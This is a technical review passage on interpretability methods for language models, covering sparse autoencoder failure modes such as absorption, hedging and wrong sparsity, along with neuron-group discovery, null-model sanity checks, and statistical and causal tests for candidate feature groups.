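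Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It can occur even when the rare feature sometimes appears without the common one. In an artificial example where the rare feature came with the common one 95 percent of the time, the common feature's latent fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were active.

An SAE that is too narrow to give every feature a latent can reduce its reconstruction error by hedging, which means mixing part of a missing feature into an existing latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with one latent on two features. The first was active on 25 percent of inputs, and the second was active on a fifth of those inputs and on no others. The latent's direction gave the second feature about a quarter of the weight of the first. PCA would make almost the same mistake, since the leading eigenvector of the covariance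 has the same proportions.

The latent included a negative amount of the second feature when that feature was more common without the first. A stronger L1 penalty prevented mixing when the features had a weak positive correlation, but not when they were negatively correlated or when one implied the other. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents could now represent, the old latents should shift more along the new latents' directions than along random directions. They did so at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, most strongly at 4,096 and below. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took over part of an older latent for the HTML attribute that links to them.

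Changing the width therefore trades one error for the other. *Matryoshka* SAEs reduce absorption by making small subsets of the latents reconstruct the activations on their own, but they hedge more because these subsets are narrow. Chanin and colleagues give the subsets adjustable weights in the loss so that the two errors partly cancel. In an artificial example with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect results. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three.

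**The wrong number of active latents.** Many SAEs fix the average number of latents active per token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE that allowed 11 active latents learned every feature. An SAE that allowed 18 still learned many correctly, but when only 5 were allowed, every latent was a mixture of features.

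With five active latents, the trained SAE had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the correct dictionary (4.88), so a researcher who compared them by this measure would choose the wrong one. Training longer would not help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove, for a simple case, that gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary when the limit on active latents is too low. An SAE that started with too low a limit did not fully recover when the limit was later corrected, but one that started with too high a limit did.

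The correct number of active latents is unknown for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose comparing the SAE's decoder columns. In their artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity between columns was lowest at the correct number. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and SAEs near that number were also best at detecting labelled concepts with a few latents. Many public SAEs allow fewer than 100 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out numbers that are too low, since the similarity can stay near its minimum over a wide range. The measure is also less suitable for neuron groups that really share members, such as the weekday groups in GPT-2, because their true columns should be similar.

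### Groups of latents that are active together

Co-occurrence can help a researcher decide which latents to interpret together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for clusters of SAE latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair of latents by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They then removed weak links until the largest cluster had at most 200 latents.

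One cluster in Gemma responded to the word "of" in phrases about quantities. One latent was active in every case, and others distinguished "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" latent was stronger than the "all of" latent for "many of" and weaker for "almost all of". The cluster therefore contains information about quantity that a list of its latents would not show.

Some pairs of latents were active together more often than expected by chance, but such pairs were rarer in wider SAEs, and clusters were smaller. So part of the clustering depends on the SAE rather than the model. Jaccard similarity also tends to miss hierarchies. If a specific feature always occurs with a general one that is 100 times as common, their similarity is only 0.01.

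In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such groups affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts, such as three examples of countries and their capitals followed by "The capital city of China is". In each layer, they kept any latent that was among the five most active on at least one token. They then linked latents in adjacent layers whose activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt, removed latents active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text, and treated each connected set as a module.

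Correlations over a prompt of about 30 tokens can't establish a group on their own. If two latents are active only on the word "China", their correlation can be 1 even if one represents the country and the other represents the spelling. The evidence that the modules affect the model's answer comes from changing them. Before any change, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent. Setting the China module to zero made "Madrid" the top answer at 39 percent, followed by other capitals. Removing the "capital city" module instead made "the" most likely, with "China" and "Beijing" each below 7 percent.

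The researchers then removed one module and amplified another, using differently worded prompts. They counted a success when the model answered as if the prompt had asked about the amplified module:

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, using only the most influential latent for each concept or relation succeeded 83, 83 and 75 percent of the time. The modules did better, but they also changed the model in more layers. Because the residual stream carries information forward, a module may partly consist of the same feature repeated in successive layers, rather than several features working together.

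Removing country modules left accuracy at 100 percent on the other country questions and 93 percent on translation. Removing verb modules was less specific, reducing accuracy to between 63 and 73 percent on all three tasks. Deng and colleagues also selected modules partly by hand. In the country task, they did this by checking which removals changed the answers in the expected way. The removal results are therefore less independent than the steering results.

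### Choosing text that separates the features

If features co-occur because of the text, the researcher can change the text or condition on topic by subtracting each topic's average activations before computing the covariance. For example, suppose a topic makes up 1 percent of the text, and two features are each independently active on 10 percent of the topic's tokens and nowhere else. Their correlation is about 0.1 across all text but zero within the topic.

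Using only text on that topic also makes the groups easier to find, as with the sentences chosen for SNMF. A group whose neurons shift by σ would pass the pairwise test after about 4,500 tokens. But the researcher needs accurate topic labels, and if the labels are too broad, correlations from subtopics remain. A feature that is active on every token of a topic also cannot be detected, because it no longer varies.

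Balanced data can remove the correlation between chosen features. For two features, the researcher collects equal amounts of text with neither, only the first, only the second, and both. Covering every combination of 20 features would take more than a million kinds of text. Balancing each pair of features is enough to make the correlations zero, and this can take as few as 24 combinations. But each feature would then be present in half the texts, and many of the combinations would be unnatural, so groups found in such text may not behave the same way in ordinary text. Some combinations are also impossible. For example, no text contains the word "short" without containing a word that starts with "s".

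*Contrastive inputs* are pairs of texts that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels the effect of their shared topic. As with labelled text, a small sample is enough. A neuron that shifts by σ stands out among 10,000 with about 37 pairs. But researchers must already know which feature to look for, so they can only test for groups they already suspect. The pairs must also be well matched. Replacing "Christmas" with "Easter" changes the season and the spelling as well as the holiday, so neurons for all three would appear in the difference.

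## Whether the groups found are ones the model uses

A group of neurons can be statistically real and still play no part in the model's computation. Amplifying SNMF's neuron groups and removing modules of co-occurring latents both changed the models' output, so models do use some groups. These are hard to tell apart from groups that only look meaningful, because activations contain structure from the text as well as structure the model learned.

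### Interpretable latents in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method for finding learned features should find few in it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random embedding every time a token occurred, so that a token no longer had a consistent representation.

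A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated that latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in small models, which agrees with the finding in *Towards Monosemanticity* that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

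The likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most positions. Suppose the embeddings have the form x = D·z + ε, where only a few entries of z are nonzero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

W·x = (W·D)·z + W·ε.

The directions have changed, but an SAE can still find the same sparse z. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random MLP can make data look sparser than it was, and they leave open which effect matters more. Untrained layers can contain neuron groups for the same reason.

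One difference was that latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas those in random models mostly kept responding to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have learned something from training, but not that they learn nothing from it.

### Random directions that pass the usual tests

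Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They froze the decoder at random values, froze the encoder at random values, or kept each decoder column at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting concepts with a few latents, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

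They also scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a causal test of whether changing some latents alters one attribute of an entity in the model's answers without altering the others. A successful intervention is therefore not enough to show that a direction is one of the model's features.

However, the 0.8 limit still lets columns learn a good deal about real features. Up to 36 percent of a column's squared length can come from training, so a column can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would typically reach about 0.02.

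Artificial data provide a cleaner test. Korznikov and colleagues generated data with 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When the features varied widely in frequency, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which are also the easiest to detect from a covariance.

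### Explicit alternative hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability researchers should treat their findings as statistical estimates and test them against explicit alternatives. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

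To run such a test, a researcher applies the whole method to B null models, such as copies of the network with random weights, and computes

p-value = (1 + number of null results at least as strong as the real one) / (B + 1).

Méloux and colleagues compared linear probes for sentiment in BERT with probes on 100 random copies of the network. Probes on every layer of the trained network easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable.

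A layer can fail this test and still contain the information. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the comparison measures what the trained layers add. Other nulls test different things. For example, randomising a single block tests whether that block matters.

Several explanations may fit equally well, even with more data or better nulls. Méloux and colleagues give an example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither, but removing both breaks the computation.

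Neurons that share a feature can easily be redundant in this way. In the codes that Adler and colleagues describe, every neuron in a group computes the whole feature. A covariance search helps here because A and B always vary together, so it would group them and they could be removed as a pair. Backup pathways in later layers can also hide the effect of an ablation, and the search would not help with those.

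### Well-matched latents that never activate

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) measured how well geometry predicts causal effects when the true features are known. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs on the compressed activations, matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar decoder column, and removed that latent while only its feature was active. The score was the change in the feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs.

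One SAE allowed 4 active latents and recovered all 22 features. The other allowed 13 and was deliberately poor. Across both, cosine similarity correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the causal score. Among latents that activated in a later run, the correlation was 0.86 for the good SAE and 0.47 for the poor one, so cosine similarity was less informative for the SAE that needed more checking.

Some latents never activated when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In the first run, this was true of 2 of the 22 matched latents in the good SAE and 17 of 22 in the poor one. The paper's abstract describes the 17 as up to 77 percent of the features that passed a standard cosine similarity threshold of 0.90, but only one of the 17 had passed it. The later run gives a fairer figure for the poor SAE: 3 of the 18 latents that passed never activated for their feature. The good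 SAE again had 2 of 22, both with cosine similarities above 0.999.

In the later run, every inert latent came from a pair of features that the network stored in opposite directions. The SAE used one latent for both, and because latents can't be negative, it activated for only one of them. Forcing the latent to a negative value still produced the second feature in the output, so a direction can be useful for steering a model even if its latent doesn't help with monitoring.

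Covariance also can't distinguish a direction v from its opposite, since v·vᵀ is the same for v and −v. If one feature raises ten neurons and another lowers the same ten, they produce a single spike. This could easily happen with gated neurons, so a researcher should look separately at the tokens at each end of a group's direction.

Bal also audited a public SAE for GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts. Only seven had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never activated. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate for real models.

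### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same data should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on MLP outputs, varying only the random initialization. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching on encoder vectors and matching on decoder vectors both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

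By this definition, two SAEs with 32,000 latents each shared 42 percent of them in Pythia 160M. Two with 131,000 latents each shared 30 percent in Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries, and it was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

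This agreement is far above chance, since unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never reach 0.7. But some unshared latents still looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE had almost nothing in common with it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether stable latents, those that reappear across separately trained SAEs, matter more to the model. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared. They then removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents were active less often. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

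They also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupied similar subspaces, which suggests another instance of the rotation problem, with each run learning different axes for the same region. However, these subspaces had an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap considerably, which weakens this evidence.

For PCA, agreement between runs on the same text is not evidence at all, because the eigenvectors are always the same.

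### Why a quadratic response cannot single out enough directions

Another way to test what a model uses is to push its activations in different directions and see how strongly it reacts to each. If a model computes with features in superposition, each active feature causes slight interference along the others. The model has to suppress this interference while still responding to real features, so it should react more to a push along one feature than to an equally large push along a mixture of two.

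Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in June 2026. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which activations near the end of the model changed by more than a set amount. They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of each pair, then fitted the model

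response to v = F(Σᵢ wᵢ·|fᵢ·v|ᶜ),

where the fᵢ are feature directions, the wᵢ are their weights, F is any increasing function and c is the exponent to estimate.

If c = 2, the sum equals the quadratic form vᵀ·M·v, where M = Σᵢ wᵢ·fᵢ·fᵢᵀ. In d dimensions, M has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, however many features there are, so the response cannot favour more than d directions over all others. For example, three equally weighted features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane give the same response in every direction of that plane. Even with fewer features than dimensions, a mixture of two strong features gets a larger response than the weakest feature. The response can favour every feature over the mixtures only if c > 2.

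If two features are equally sensitive and at right angles, the formula implies that a push along an equal mixture of them must be 2^(1/2 − 1/c) times as large as a push along either one alone to get the same response. The table shows the extra push implied by the average exponents. *Contrastive* directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The MELBO method searches for directions with a large effect on later layers.

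| Directions | Exponent c | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 6.2% |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The differences are small, but the average exponent for contrastive directions was above 2 in all six models tested, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the features. In a toy model with known features, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and slightly misaligned ones gave values like those in the table. So the real features of language models may have higher exponents than those measured.

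A high exponent alone does not show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also note that models may have learned a general robustness to small changes instead of correcting errors in specific features.

A similar argument applies to covariance methods, because the variance along a direction v, vᵀ·Σ·v, is also a quadratic form. The eigenvectors of Σ can single out at most p directions, so if a layer has more features than neurons, they can't match every feature, however much text is used. The PCA result is consistent with this, although it comes from the residual stream rather than MLP neurons.

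The limit is less serious when searching directly for small groups, because the pattern of large covariances can reveal more groups than there are neurons. Such a search assumes that the groups are small, which is information the quadratic form doesn't contain.

### Testing a candidate group

Suppose a search of the covariance returns ten neurons and a sign for each. No single test can show that the model uses them as a group, but four tests together rule out most other explanations.

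To check that a group replicates, the researcher fixes its members and signs, then measures the average signed correlation between members in documents the search did not use. This takes far less text than the search. For the weak group from earlier sections, whose members have a correlation of about 0.001, the average over all 45 pairs would be five standard errors above zero after about 560,000 independent tokens. Finding the group with a pairwise test would take 37 million.

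Tests of the groups should check their membership as well as how well they reconstruct the activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as SAEs trained on 500 million. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of the latents from the 5-million-token run closely matched latents from the 500-million-token run. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

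Next, the researcher builds a matched null model by repeating the entire search, using the same text, on altered activations and on networks with random weights. The researcher should take the strongest group of ten from each null run, because the real search also picked its best candidates from a huge number. If the real group beats the strongest group from each of 19 null runs, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Testing 1,000 candidates separately with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 19,999 null runs for the same overall error rate.

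A group that also appears in random networks may still be one the model uses. To find out, the researcher has to intervene.

**Ablation against random groups.** The researcher removes the group's shared activity by subtracting the activations' deviation from their mean along the group's direction v, then compares the effect with that of doing the same to random groups of ten neurons from the same layer. The random groups should have the same variance, but matching it over all tokens is not enough. If a feature shifts each of ten neurons by 5σ, the activations move about 16σ along v when the feature is active. On the same tokens, a random group would typically vary by only about 1σ along its own direction, so removing its activity would change the activations much less. The researcher should therefore make the changes equally large on the tokens tested.

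A stricter control uses directions with the same overall covariance as real activations, like the differences between random prompts in the error-correction experiment. The candidate should affect predictions more than nearly all the controls do, and its effect should be concentrated on tokens where the feature is active. The researcher should also remove the ten neurons one at a time. If removing them together has a much larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, the neurons probably compensate for each other.

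The final check uses the model's weights. The members' output vectors should not cancel when added with the right signs. Ten unrelated vectors of length one sum to a vector of length about 3.2, and ten identical ones sum to a vector of length 10. Even slight agreement is detectable. In Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, which has 2,560 dimensions, an average cosine similarity of 0.02 between the ten vectors would be almost seven standard deviations above chance if unrelated outputs pointed in random directions. Real outputs may share some directions, so random groups of neurons from the same layer are a better baseline than random directions.

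The input weights can help distinguish one shared feature from two that often occur together. If all ten neurons read a similar direction in the residual stream, they probably respond to the same feature. If five read one direction and five read another, the two sets may covary only because their features occur together in the text. Co-occurrence can also shape the weights, so this evidence is not conclusive.
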